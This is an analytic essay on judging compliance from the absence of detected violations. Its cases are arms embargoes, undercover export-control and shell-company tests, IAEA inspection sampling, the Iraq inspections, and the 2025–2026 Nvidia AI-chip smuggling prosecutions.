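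Recorded small-arms imports fell by 33 per cent when a country came under embargo. The estimate was about 10 percentage points lower when the researchers excluded shipments that might have contained other military equipment. However, the data include only years in which a pair of countries recorded some trade, so they don't count it as a reduction when a supplier stopped selling completely. The true fall in recorded trade may therefore be larger.

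EU embargoes reduced recorded trade by 37 per cent. The estimated fall for UN embargoes was about 21 per cent, which was not statistically significant, and the uncertainty range included both no effect and a fall as large as the one for EU embargoes. This is too uncertain to support Baronchelli and colleagues' conclusion that UN embargoes were ineffective, which they thought was probably because such a large and varied group of states is hard to coordinate. Many UN embargoes also apply only to rebel groups, so the government can keep importing legally, and customs figures for the country might barely change even if every supplier complied.

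The study contradicts Radford and differs from Bove and Böhmelt on smuggling through neighbouring countries. Each additional neighbour under embargo changed a country's recorded small-arms imports by about 0.2 per cent, with an uncertainty range from a 6 per cent fall to a 7 per cent rise. A large average increase in declared purchases would probably have shown up.

The two 2021 studies are hard to compare. Bove and Böhmelt asked whether a country had any warring neighbour under embargo, while Baronchelli and colleagues counted all neighbours under embargo, at war or not. Bove and Böhmelt report that their result also holds for small arms when they count the number of deals, so the type of weapon may not explain the remaining difference. Baronchelli and colleagues measured the value of the trade instead. Both could be right if neighbours made more but smaller purchases, but nobody has shown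 that they did. The evidence of a rise is clearest for major weapons, and many of these are too large to smuggle easily, which is a reason to doubt that smuggling explains most of the rise.

Baronchelli and colleagues also looked for mislabelling. Many embargoes and export rules treat sporting guns leniently, so an exporter might describe military rifles as hunting rifles. Imports of sporting guns did not rise under embargoes, but they rose by about 35 per cent when the importing country was in a civil war, so the researchers considered the question open.

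### Suppliers that comply and suppliers that do not

Other research on recorded trade also finds restraint. Erickson (2013), in *Stopping the legal flow of weapons*, asked whether supplier states obeyed arms embargoes between 1981 and 2004. Much earlier work had concentrated on known violations, which are a poor basis for estimating how common compliance is. Erickson instead examined embargoes as part of each state's wider export record and found that on average they reduced its exports, even though suppliers could profit from ignoring them and faced little formal punishment. *Putting Teeth in the Tiger*, a 2009 collection of case studies edited by Brzoska and Lopez, also presents embargoes as more effective than people often think.

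Moore's *Arming the Embargoed* (2010) examined which suppliers break embargoes and why. According to Baronchelli and colleagues, Moore found that most exporters comply with UN embargoes. But some governments violated them openly, and Bove and Böhmelt report that Moore explained this as a way to send political signals and advance political interests. During the UN embargo on Yugoslavia, for example, Russia and the United Kingdom supplied missiles and combat aircraft engines to embargoed forces.

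Moore relied on open records of transfers between states. These records help identify governments that do not mind others knowing what they sell, but they miss those that hide their sales. A supplier with no violations in these records has probably not broken an embargo openly, but it may have done so in secret.

Governments may also avoid embargoing their best customers, as Baronchelli and colleagues point out. In later work on sanctions, Erickson found that states may make allowances for important relationships when they decide whom to punish. If embargoes mostly fall on countries that buy little, suppliers can comply without losing many sales. Downs and colleagues made a similar argument about undemanding treaties. To reduce the effect of this selection, Baronchelli and colleagues gave more weight to countries that resembled embargoed ones but were not under embargo, and still found a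 fall of about 29 per cent. Compliance therefore does not seem to result only from choosing easy targets, though the weighting could account only for differences that the researchers had measured.

### How recorded trade can fall while smuggling rises

Suppose a country openly imports 100 lorryloads of weapons a year and smugglers bring in another 10. After an embargo, recorded imports fall by a third, to 67. If smuggling stays at 10 loads, total supply drops from 110 to 77. But the customs records would be the same if smuggling rose to 43 loads, in which case total supply would still be 110 and the embargo would only have changed the route.

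Erickson's finding that suppliers cut their recorded exports is compatible with DellaVigna and La Ferrara's evidence of illegal profits, because most manufacturers may obey an embargo while a few break it and take over the others' customers. The more manufacturers obey, the less competition the violators face and the more they can earn from each illegal sale.

Telling the two cases apart requires evidence from inside the embargoed country or its neighbours. If the embargo has reduced total supply, weapon prices there should rise. But prices also rise when fighting gets worse, so a researcher would need to compare periods with similar levels of violence. Soldiers may also keep capturing rifles made after the embargo began, which would show that new supplies are still arriving even if recorded imports have dropped to zero.

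The neighbours' additional imports are easier to check, at least in principle. Weapons that a government bought for its own defence should still be in its depots or with its army, and an inspector could compare their serial numbers with the purchase records. An army that buys ammunition for a gun it does not own is probably buying for someone else. If the war continues after the embargo ends, a neighbour that had been buying out of fear would keep buying, while one that had been passing weapons on would import much less, because the country at war could order them directly.

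## Undercover tests and inspections with a known chance of detection

Embargo monitors rarely know what share of violations they miss. Investigators can measure it by staging violations and counting how many are stopped. Inspectors with access to a site can set the chance of detection in advance. They decide how large a violation they must be able to find, then check enough items to find one of that size, say, nine times out of ten.

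### Buying weapons technology through a front company

In 2008 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, set up a fake company with a website, rented mailboxes and fictitious staff. Its investigators used the company to seek military and dual-use goods whose export the United States restricts. Kutz (2009), in *Military And Dual-Use Technology*, presented the results to a congressional subcommittee.

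The investigators obtained goods or a firm offer in all 12 cases that Kutz described. In ten, they bought something, including a $735 switch that has medical uses but can also detonate a nuclear weapon, a $3,146 gyro chip of a type that steers missiles, and a used engine computer from an F-16 fighter. In another, they asked the price of an oscilloscope but didn't buy it because it cost more than $7,500. The seller confirmed that it would have completed the sale. In the last, a distributor lent them two encrypted radios of a model used by US special forces and offered the undercover investigator a job selling them.

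The sellers broke no law, because American companies may sell these goods at home without checking the buyer unless they know or have reason to know that the buyer intends to export them or represents a foreign government. The twelve successful purchases show that a smuggler can get goods as far as the post office without creating a record that a licensing agency would see, but they can't be used to estimate how often sellers violate export rules.

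Some sellers' voluntary checks also failed. A distributor of infrared flag patches, which help American soldiers recognise each other at night, told the GAO that he always asked customers for military identification, but he had not asked its undercover investigators. An auditor who only interviewed him about his procedures would have recorded full compliance. A body armour seller did ask for identification, but accepted a fake card that the investigators had made with ordinary software.

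The investigators then tested the export controls. They obtained dummy versions of some items from the manufacturers, packed them in plain boxes with false shipping papers, and mailed them to a country that smugglers use as a transit point. Foreign police who knew about the test confirmed that nobody had opened the boxes, then sent them back.

Kutz did not state how many boxes the GAO mailed, and identified only two of the items, the gyro chip and an accelerometer. If there were only two boxes, the result would be compatible with a detection rate as high as 78 per cent, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. Ten boxes would lower that bound to 26 per cent. The reaction of law-enforcement officials is more informative. They were not surprised, and officials from several agencies told the GAO that they had no practical way to find controlled goods consistently in innocent-looking parcels.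 If customs officers opened one such parcel in a thousand, a smuggler who mailed 20 would have a 98 per cent chance of never being caught at the border.

But smugglers can also be caught outside customs. The Justice Department reported that more than 145 defendants faced charges for export-control violations in the 2008 fiscal year. In one earlier case, immigration agents used an undercover company to catch a man trying to buy the same type of accelerometer for export to China. The GAO did not measure how often such operations succeed, so its test probably understates smugglers' overall risk of being caught. The test gives more reason to discount an absence of customs seizures as evidence of compliance than to discount an absence of prosecutions.

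### Asking for anonymous companies

In December 2009 a search of a plane in Bangkok revealed North Korean arms bound for Iran, in violation of international sanctions. A New Zealand shell company had leased the plane, and there was no information about who controlled the company. Shell companies are legal entities with little or no business of their own, and most have lawful uses. But if nobody can identify a shell company's owner, investigators who trace an arms deal to the company cannot trace it any further.

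*Global Shell Games*, by Findley, Nielson and Sharman, cites the Bangkok case as a reason to test how easily someone could obtain an untraceable company. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering, requires countries to ensure that the authorities can identify a company's real owner. In practice, this depends on whether corporate service providers, the businesses that set up companies, ask their customers for proof of identity.

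The researchers invented 21 consultants and sent 7,466 emails in their names to 3,773 providers in 182 countries. Each consultant asked what a company would cost and which identity documents the provider needed. The researchers randomly assigned different versions of the email so that differences in the replies would reflect the customer's apparent risk and not the type of provider. They counted a reply as fully compliant if the provider asked for a certified copy of government-issued photo ID, such as a passport, and as non-compliant if the provider offered a company without asking for any identity documents.

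Among the providers that replied, 48 per cent did not ask for proper identification and 22 per cent asked for none at all. About half of the approaches in the international sample and more than three-quarters in a separate American sample received no reply. Providers might have ignored these emails as suspicious, which would be a form of compliance. To check, the researchers sent the silent providers a harmless email that asked little more than whether they were still in business. The vast majority did not answer that either, so most of the non-replies were not due to caution.

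In the international sample, 8.4 per cent of approaches, including emails that went unanswered, led to an offer with no identity check, or about one in 12. A criminal needs only one willing provider, so the remaining 92 per cent is less reassuring than it might look. If she wrote to 30 providers chosen at random, she would have about a 93 per cent chance of at least one such offer.

The results for the main versions of the email in the international sample were as follows, as shares of all approaches.

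| Version of the email | Approaches | No reply | Offered a company with no identity documents | Asked for certified identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer from a low-risk country | 1,118 | 45% | 8.7% | 18.9% |
| Same, mentioning penalties for breaking the rules | 383 | 50% | 7.6% | 15.9% |
| Same, offering extra payment for confidentiality | 381 | 50% | 6.0% | 14.2% |
| Government procurement consultant from a high-corruption country | 429 | 54% | 8.9% | 15.2% |
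| Consultant to Muslim charities, from a country associated with terrorism | 425 | 58% | 5.4% | 15.3% |

Providers were more wary of the customer with the terrorism profile, but the one with the corruption profile could get an anonymous company as easily as a Norwegian could. Findley and colleagues concluded that offering extra money encouraged providers to break the rules, because fewer of them then asked for certified documents. Their figures are less clear, because the share offering a company with no documents also fell. The bribe seems to have put off some strict providers as well as some lax ones.

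The experiment also shows that a lack of prosecutions can be an accurate sign that providers obey domestic law without being a sign that they follow an international rule. In the American sample, 41.5 per cent of the providers that replied asked for no identity documents, and only ten of the 1,722 providers met the full international standard. But the United States did not regulate these providers at the time, so most of them were probably not breaking American law.

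Several countries that did regulate their providers had near-perfect results, and providers in tax havens were significantly more likely to follow the rules than those in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. An official who had received no complaints about anonymous companies would have been largely right to infer compliance in one of those well-regulated countries, but wrong to infer it in Delaware. *Anonymous shell companies*, an analysis of 1,639 firms in 176 countries by Allred, Findley and colleagues, also found that firms in the mostly rich member states of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development complied less than those in developing countries.

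The experiment recorded offers, not completed sales. Some providers might have asked for a passport when the customer came to pay, and others might have accepted a forged one. The measured rate could therefore overstate or understate how many untraceable companies a criminal could buy.

The researchers later repeated the experiment to see whether stricter laws had helped, and compared both rounds with a database of financial regulations in 61 jurisdictions (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022, *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*). By 2015 even the jurisdictions with the weakest rules had better rules on paper than most of the leading jurisdictions had in 1990. Offshore centres, which had come under particular pressure to reform, did well in the first round of emails, so the new laws had probably changed behaviour there. But in the second round, in 2020 and 2021, the researchers made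 5,400 comparable approaches and saw no overall improvement. They thought that performance might have declined. These results were preliminary, but they are a reason not to treat a new law as evidence that people are obeying it.

### How nuclear inspectors choose their chance of detection

The safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) are checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a state declares all its nuclear material and IAEA inspectors verify the declaration. Since inspectors cannot measure all of the material every day, the agency has to decide how much missing material matters and how quickly it needs to detect the loss.

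The IAEA bases the amount on the "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount of material from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. A significant quantity is 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 (the isotope that sustains a chain reaction) in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium.

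The agency times its inspections by estimating how long a state would need to turn each material into metal parts for a bomb. Plutonium metal would take about seven to ten days, pure plutonium compounds one to three weeks, plutonium in used reactor fuel one to three months, and low-enriched uranium three to 12 months. These estimates cautiously assume that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs. A yearly inspection might detect the theft of low-enriched uranium in time, but on the same schedule a state could turn plutonium metal into bomb parts as much as 51 weeks before the next inspection.

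The significant quantity also determines how many items an inspector should check. Suppose a store holds 100 sealed containers, each with 0.8 kilograms of plutonium. A state that wants 8 kilograms must empty at least ten of them, and may refill them with something worthless. The inspector measures the contents of randomly chosen containers and wants at least a 90 per cent chance of picking one or more that the state emptied.

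If she checks *n* of the *N* containers, any particular fake has a chance of 1 − *n*/*N* of escaping. If there are *r* fakes, and if each escapes independently, the chance that she misses them all is (1 − *n*/*N*)ʳ. She sets this equal to β, the chance of missing that she is prepared to accept, and solves for *n*:

n = N(1 − β^(1/r))

With 100 containers, ten fakes and a β of 0.1, the tenth root of β is about 0.794. That makes *n* about 100 × (1 − 0.794), or 20.6, so she should check 21 containers.

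Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, explain that the agency's formula approximates an exact one. It is only approximate because the fakes do not escape detection independently. Each genuine container the inspector checks leaves fewer places in her sample. The difference is small in this example. By the exact calculation, 20 containers would be enough, and checking 21 gives a detection probability of nearly 92 per cent.

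The number of checks depends on how the material is packed. If each container held 4 kilograms, a state would need to empty only two, and the inspector would have to check 69 of the 100. A larger store also needs more checks. With 1,000 containers of 0.8 kilograms, a state would still need to empty only ten, but the inspector would have to check 206. An inspector looking for ten missing AI servers among thousands would face the same problem.

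The formula assumes that all the containers hold the same amount. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* examines the case where the amounts vary and the state empties as few containers as possible. Suppose five of the 100 containers hold 1.6 kilograms each. A state that knows this can take 8 kilograms by emptying those five, and an inspector who checks 21 containers at random then has only about a 70 per cent chance of finding a fake.

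A state could also take a tenth of the plutonium from every container. Any container the inspector chose would then be short, but a quick measurement might not reveal the loss. Inspectors therefore combine rough measurements of many items with precise measurements of a few. A poor instrument can miss even an empty container. If the inspector's device detects only half of the fakes it measures, her 21 checks have about a 67 per cent chance of finding one, instead of 92 per cent.

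States can also try to deceive the inspectors who take the sample. The IAEA's list of possible concealment methods includes dummy fuel assemblies, false records, and borrowing material from another facility for the duration of a visit. Inspectors can counter borrowing by visiting both facilities at once or arriving at short notice. They cannot calculate how well a state will cheat, so the 90 per cent in the formula applies only if these precautions work.

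If inspectors have about a 90 per cent chance of detecting the loss of a bomb's worth of plutonium, and false alarms are rare, a clean inspection is strong evidence that no such amount is missing, with a likelihood ratio of about 10. It is weak evidence against a smaller theft, because a state that empties one container has a 79 per cent chance of escaping detection. The International Atomic Energy Agency accepts this because one container does not hold enough plutonium for a bomb, and it also compares a facility's accounts over time to detect a series of small thefts.

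### From declared containers to a whole country

An inspector can only sample from a list of what a state has declared. If the state enriches uranium at a site it should have reported but did not, that site has no chance of selection, however many declared containers the inspector opens.

The agency addresses undeclared sites through its "broader conclusion", a finding that all nuclear material in a state remains in peaceful activities. To qualify, a state needs a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol, a further agreement that gives the agency more information and access to more places. The state must report, for example, on its uranium mines and on certain exports and imports that ordinary safeguards do not cover. Inspectors can take environmental samples, which may contain traces of undeclared work.

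The agency's staff then evaluate everything they know about the state. The agency draws the broader conclusion only if they find no indication that anyone has diverted declared material, secretly produced material at a declared facility, or kept undeclared material or activities elsewhere in the country. It first reached that conclusion for a state in 1999.

The IAEA's broader conclusion now covers 75 states, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c): Safeguards Implementation Report for 2025* (2026). The agency is still evaluating another 63 states that have both agreements, which does not mean it has accused them of violations. In 2024, when the broader conclusion also covered 75 states, the IAEA concluded for 61 others only that their declared material had remained in peaceful use.

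The IAEA does not treat the absence of detected violations as enough to show compliance. For 2025 it found no indication of a proliferation concern in Ukraine, according to the European Union, but it could not draw its broader conclusion that all nuclear material in the country remained in peaceful use, because the war prevented inspectors from verifying some of it. The IAEA has also stopped drawing any conclusion about states that still have an outdated agreement for countries with little nuclear material, because that agreement limits what inspectors can verify. Many of these states are probably complying, but the agency has too little evidence of its own to confirm that.

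Iran is a more worrying case. After Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear sites in June 2025, inspectors lost access to the sites and to the highly enriched uranium that Iran had declared. In January 2026 the International Atomic Energy Agency warned Iran that without declarations and access it could not conclude that nobody had diverted the material (IAEA 2026). Iran replied that attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards legally untenable. By refusing to issue a finding, the agency avoids implying that it inspected the material and found no diversion.

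The broader conclusion has no calculated error rate like the one for the 100 containers. Nobody knows how many undeclared facilities exist or what share of them environmental samples and satellite images would reveal, so the conclusion rests on expert judgement. A mistake could also become harder to correct, because the agency may reduce inspections at some facilities once it has reached the broader conclusion for a state.

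### Iraq before 1991

Iraq accepted comprehensive safeguards in 1972. In the 1980s the agency's inspectors visited Tuwaitha, a nuclear research centre near Baghdad, about twice a year to check the reactor fuel that Iraq had declared. They found the fuel where it should have been, and the agency reported no diversion.

This was correct, but Iraq was secretly trying to enrich uranium for a bomb with undeclared equipment. Some of the work took place in buildings at Tuwaitha that inspectors did not visit, and some at undeclared sites such as Tarmiya, north of Baghdad. The safeguards agreement allowed special inspections beyond the usual locations, but the agency had never used that power to search an undeclared site.

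The programme became known only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in the country. A defector described the enrichment equipment, and satellite images helped inspectors track it. In June 1991 Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots as inspectors photographed lorries carrying the equipment away. Iraq admitted to the enrichment programme in July, and in September inspectors found documents about the design of a nuclear weapon.

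The earlier inspections had a reasonable chance of detecting missing fuel but almost no chance of detecting the secret enrichment plant at Tarmiya. Their clean results were therefore about as likely if Iraq wanted a bomb as if it did not (a likelihood ratio close to 1). A government with such a plant has a strong reason to keep its declared fuel fully accounted for, since a missing fuel rod would bring inspectors to the country to investigate.

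Even the evidence about declared fuel was weaker than it looked. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from that fuel, but the war interrupted it. The agency estimated that a state with everything else ready could convert uranium from such fuel within three months. Inspectors visited about every six months, so Iraq might have been able to finish the work before anyone noticed that the fuel was gone.

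The IAEA says it moved towards assessing each state as a whole because undeclared nuclear activities had been discovered in some states with comprehensive agreements. Iraq was the most prominent of these, and North Korea's declarations had also proved unreliable. In 1993 the agency began Programme 93+2, a reform intended to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct. This led to the model Additional Protocol in 1997. Under the protocol, Iraq would have had to describe every building at Tuwaitha and give inspectors access to them all. Tarmiya would still have been hard to find without a tip, but hiding a whole programme would have been much riskier.

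### Iraq in 2002 and 2003

UN inspectors spent most of the 1990s dismantling Iraq's nuclear, chemical, biological and missile programmes. They left in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes, and returned in November 2002 under a Security Council resolution that gave Iraq a final opportunity to disarm. Between then and their withdrawal in March 2003, just before the American-led invasion, the UN's chemical, biological and missile inspectors carried out more than 700 inspections at about 400 sites. A separate IAEA team looked for nuclear work.

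UN inspectors in Iraq found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons, and the IAEA reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. The American and British governments believed Iraq was hiding its weapons. Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, told the Security Council in February 2003 that Iraqi officials were moving banned items before inspectors arrived. Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, had already used the saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence.

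They had serious grounds for suspicion. Iraq had hidden a nuclear programme from inspectors in the 1980s, and in the 1990s it had lied for years about producing biological weapons. The Council had also required Iraq to give a full account of its weapons, but the accounts it gave had large gaps. Hans Blix, who led the chemical, biological and missile inspectors, told the Council in January 2003 that an Iraqi air force document left about 6,500 chemical bombs unaccounted for. But a government can fail to account for old weapons either because it has hidden them or because it has destroyed them without keeping proper records.

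Suppose an official was 90 per cent sure that Iraq had stockpiles, and inspectors then found none. If the inspectors had a 70 per cent chance of missing stockpiles that existed, Bayes' rule would lower her confidence only to 86 per cent. If they had a 30 per cent chance of missing them, her confidence would fall to 73 per cent. She could reasonably remain suspicious in either case, but the clean results could not make her more suspicious. Only separate evidence of concealment could, such as the intercepted conversations that Powell played to the Security Council. The value of that evidence depended on whether he had interpreted it correctly.

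The chance of missing large stockpiles was also probably well below what it had been in the 1980s, because inspectors could enter undeclared sites without warning and had years of earlier records to work from. Blix's team also found other violations, including Iraq's Al Samoud 2 missile, which exceeded the permitted range of 150 kilometres. Iraq began destroying the missiles in March. This shows that Iraq could not control everything the inspectors learned, but it does not prove that they would have found hidden nerve gas, which is easier to conceal than a missile programme.

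Intelligence agencies also told the inspectors where to look. Blix later said that the inspectors had visited dozens of suggested sites, found something at only three, and found no weapons of mass destruction at any of them. This should have counted as stronger evidence against the weapons' existence than finding none at the same number of randomly chosen sites, because tips from people who knew where the weapons were should mostly have led inspectors to them. The failed tips were also a reason to doubt the sources behind the official's original 90 per cent.

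After the invasion, the United States set up the Iraq Survey Group to find the weapons. It had more than a thousand staff, captured documents, and access to Iraqi scientists and officials who no longer had a government to protect. In its final report in 2004, the group concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991 and had no stockpiles when the war began. It also judged that Saddam Hussein wanted to regain the ability to make such weapons once sanctions ended. The group's failure to find stockpiles is persuasive because it had far better access than the UN inspectors, and the governments that sent it had hoped for the opposite result.

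The survey group recovered a small number of old chemical munitions. In 2014 The New York Times reported that American troops had found about 5,000 chemical warheads, shells and bombs in Iraq between 2004 and 2011. These were remnants from before 1991, many corroded, and not the active arsenal the governments had described. The inspectors of 2003 had been right about the arsenal, but 700 clean inspections could not have shown that no chemical shell remained anywhere in Iraq.

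## AI chip export controls: reported cases and estimates of hidden smuggling

Since October 2022 the United States has required companies to get a licence to export advanced AI chips to China. Most of the known smuggling involves chips designed by Nvidia. In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters in Taipei that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". By the end of 2026 a contractor had pleaded guilty in a case involving $2.5 billion of servers, and Huang had told the US Senate that he believed smuggling was happening.

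### What the statement of May 2025 rested on

Huang was confident because Nvidia's newest systems weighed nearly two tonnes, too much to carry away in a backpack, and because customers monitored themselves carefully so that they could keep buying. But smugglers can hire a freight company to move heavy systems, and a customer who secretly resells chips has as much reason as an honest one to deny reselling them.

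Nvidia visited some buyers. *Diversion and resale* (2026), an estimate of smuggling to China by the research institute Epoch AI, quotes reporting that a broker's $120 million order was large enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia staff. The staff were checking that the equipment was properly installed, which does not show whether it will stay there. Smugglers who know that large orders trigger inspections can also try to avoid them by placing several small orders.

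The Commerce Department, which enforces the controls, had little capacity to look for violations itself. According to Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, one export control officer was responsible for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. Much of the alleged smuggling passed through that region. With so few checks, the department would probably have found nothing whether or not smuggling was common.

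Journalists, however, had found evidence of diversion. Epoch AI cites a July 2024 Wall Street Journal investigation that counted more than 70 distributors of banned chips on Chinese online marketplaces and spoke to 25 of them. A month later, The New York Times reported nearly 100 shops claiming to sell the chips and spoke to 11. Some of these sellers may have been boasting, but their claims were still evidence. It would have been more accurate for Huang to say that Nvidia had not confirmed any cases.

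### The Super Micro case

In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged three people linked to Super Micro, a California company that builds servers with Nvidia's chips. They were Wally Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Steven Chang, a general manager in Taiwan; and Willy Sun, a contractor. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of Super Micro's servers in 2024 and 2025 while posing as their final user. Prosecutors allege that a shipping firm repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and that most of the servers went to China.

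They give a firm figure for only part of the scheme. They say at least $510 million of servers went to China illegally between late April and mid-May 2025. Those are almost exactly the weeks before Huang said there was no evidence of diversion.

Super Micro's own compliance staff had become suspicious, and as the buyer's orders grew, they put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked to remove the holds, and that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases suggesting that the buyer had enough data-centre space for its orders.

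In August 2025 the compliance team counted 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Prosecutors allege that the auditors were looking at non-working replicas and that the real servers had already left for China.

If that is true, the auditors could have found the dummies by switching on a few units, but not by looking at more of them, because each dummy looked like a server. If only a tenth of the 2,107 units had been dummies, testing 22 at random would have given about a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one. If all of them were dummies, one test would have been enough. Testing a boxed server takes power, cooling and time, which may be why auditors prefer to count. But a count of casings has a likelihood ratio close to 1 when the people being audited can make casings.

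The Commerce Department arranged its own inspection of the same buyer in December 2025. Prosecutors say Sun and another broker prepared some of the same dummies for this inspection, using a hair dryer to loosen serial-number stickers and move them. Security cameras filmed the two brokers. According to EconoTimes, prosecutors also allege that Sun posed as an assistant at the buyer's law firm and answered questions.

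Sun pleaded guilty to four counts on 8 October 2026, including conspiracies to break export controls and obstruct justice, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). EconoTimes dates his written plea agreement to 12 November. The agreement requires him to give information and testify if prosecutors ask.

His plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but it does not prove every detail of the indictment or the guilt of the other two. *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Liaw denies the charges. He is due in court in May 2027, and Chang remains at large. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, which says the three men deceived it.

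In August 2026 Super Micro announced that an inquiry led by its board had found no evidence that current members of senior management knew of the alleged scheme, according to Gerut (2026). This is another inference from a lack of evidence, and it is narrow because "current" excludes Liaw, who had resigned from the board. The defendants also allegedly used encrypted messaging apps, so the company's files may hold few of their messages to each other. Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry, which is running a separate investigation, complained in November that Super Micro had given it only limited cooperation, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*. Super Micro says it has been responsive.

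### Other prosecutions

The Justice and Commerce departments said in November 2026 that they had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. EconoTimes examined five cases with 14 defendants. Some of these cases have ended in guilty pleas. In one, a judge excluded key evidence. If that prosecution fails, the case may be left out of later tallies of violations even if the chips did reach China.

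The smugglers' paperwork often looked ordinary. In a Florida case that the U.S. Department of Justice announced in November 2025, the chips were bought by a company called Janford Realtor, which prosecutors say had never completed a property deal. In a Texas case, prosecutors allege that warehouse workers replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a nonexistent brand. One defendant has pleaded guilty, and Epoch AI reports, based on the plea deal, that 1,776 chips are believed to have reached China. In Los Angeles, prosecutors described shipments labelled for Malaysia or Singapore. Exports to those countries did not require a licence at the time, so the papers appeared valid when the goods left the United States, and the licensing agency had no application to examine.

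Some of the alleged schemes failed. According to The Daily Signal, a criminal complaint against Zheng, Kelly and English describes an attempt to order 750 servers, 600 of them containing restricted chips, for about $170 million through companies in Thailand. Adding up every charge would therefore overstate how many chips reached China, and Epoch AI leaves out attempts that are known to have failed.

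In August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, indicted nine people over 130 servers, 74 of which allegedly entered China. The site where the servers were supposed to run had passed an inspection even though it could not have run all 130, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs*. An inspector could have discovered this by comparing the site's electricity supply with what the servers needed.

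### Megaspeed's missing chips

Megaspeed is a company in Singapore that rents out computing power. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed imported Nvidia hardware worth at least $4.6 billion, containing at least 136,000 chips, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia had catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips across Megaspeed's sites, which left about 50,000, or 37 per cent of the imports, unaccounted for.

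This works like a mirror comparison, but with an inventory instead of a second country's customs records. The gap has similar innocent explanations. Imports that arrived after the inventory would be missing from it. Huang told senators that data centres often keep computers in boxes for weeks or months before installing them. Megaspeed might also have lawfully sold some equipment to another company in the region. But none of these explanations is satisfactory without documents, because a company that owns $4.6 billion of hardware should be able to show where it is.

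The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, after its monitoring systems detected possible diversion, and in May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of its sales to the company. In June, American agents and Singaporean police carried out an on-site end-use check and interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the same month. Officials did not confirm a criminal investigation until November 2026, about two years after their inquiries began, and they announced no charges. Megaspeed says it obeys all laws, according to El País's *EE.UU. abre una causa penal contra Megaspeed por la venta ilegal*.

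Nvidia's public position changed more slowly than its private one. In December 2025, six months after it cut off Megaspeed, it was still calling reports of such smuggling schemes "far-fetched", according to Gizmodo. After the Super Micro indictment, a spokesperson said Nvidia gave no service or support to diverted systems and that "the enforcement mechanisms are rigorous and effective", according to Tom's Hardware's *The Super Micro AI accelerator smuggling scandal*. The indictment shows that enforcement can work, but it also describes a scheme that ran long enough to buy $2.5 billion of servers.

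On 3 December 2026, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He said Nvidia had complied with the export controls and had not sold restricted chips to any customer that it believed was diverting them. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of lying about the evidence. He denied this and said, "It is my belief that Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China."

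Huang said Nvidia had found no proof against Megaspeed and was still investigating, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*. But he said Megaspeed had blocked some of Nvidia's inspections. He told the committee that Nvidia came to suspect Megaspeed of keeping some boxes from its inspectors, and that Nvidia's general counsel then put Megaspeed on a list of companies it would not sell to.

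The lack of proof therefore covers only the boxes that Megaspeed let Nvidia see. The refusal is itself evidence of diversion, because a company that has sold its chips has more reason to keep inspectors out. For example, if 60 per cent of companies diverting chips would block an inspection, and 15 per cent of honest companies would do so to protect their customers' privacy, an inspector who had thought diversion and honesty equally likely would be 80 per cent sure of diversion after a refusal. The true percentages are unknown, but Nvidia evidently thought the refusal serious enough to give up a customer worth billions of dollars.

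There are reasons to want a more independent check than Nvidia's. Huang acknowledged at the hearing that he had not told Nvidia's board about his past personal relationship with Megaspeed's former chief executive. It was also unclear who at Nvidia was responsible for export compliance. Lawmakers said that Huang had described the general counsel as in charge of it, but that the general counsel had told them he was not.

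### From reported cases to a total

Epoch AI tried to estimate how many chips smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. It measured them in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. A newer B200 counts as more than two.

Its researchers first listed the cases in indictments and news reports, which came to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Super Micro accounts for about 141,000 H100-equivalents, Megaspeed for 111,000, and all the other cases together for about 30,000. Before the Super Micro indictment, the total from the same list would have been half as large, although all the servers in that case had already been bought.

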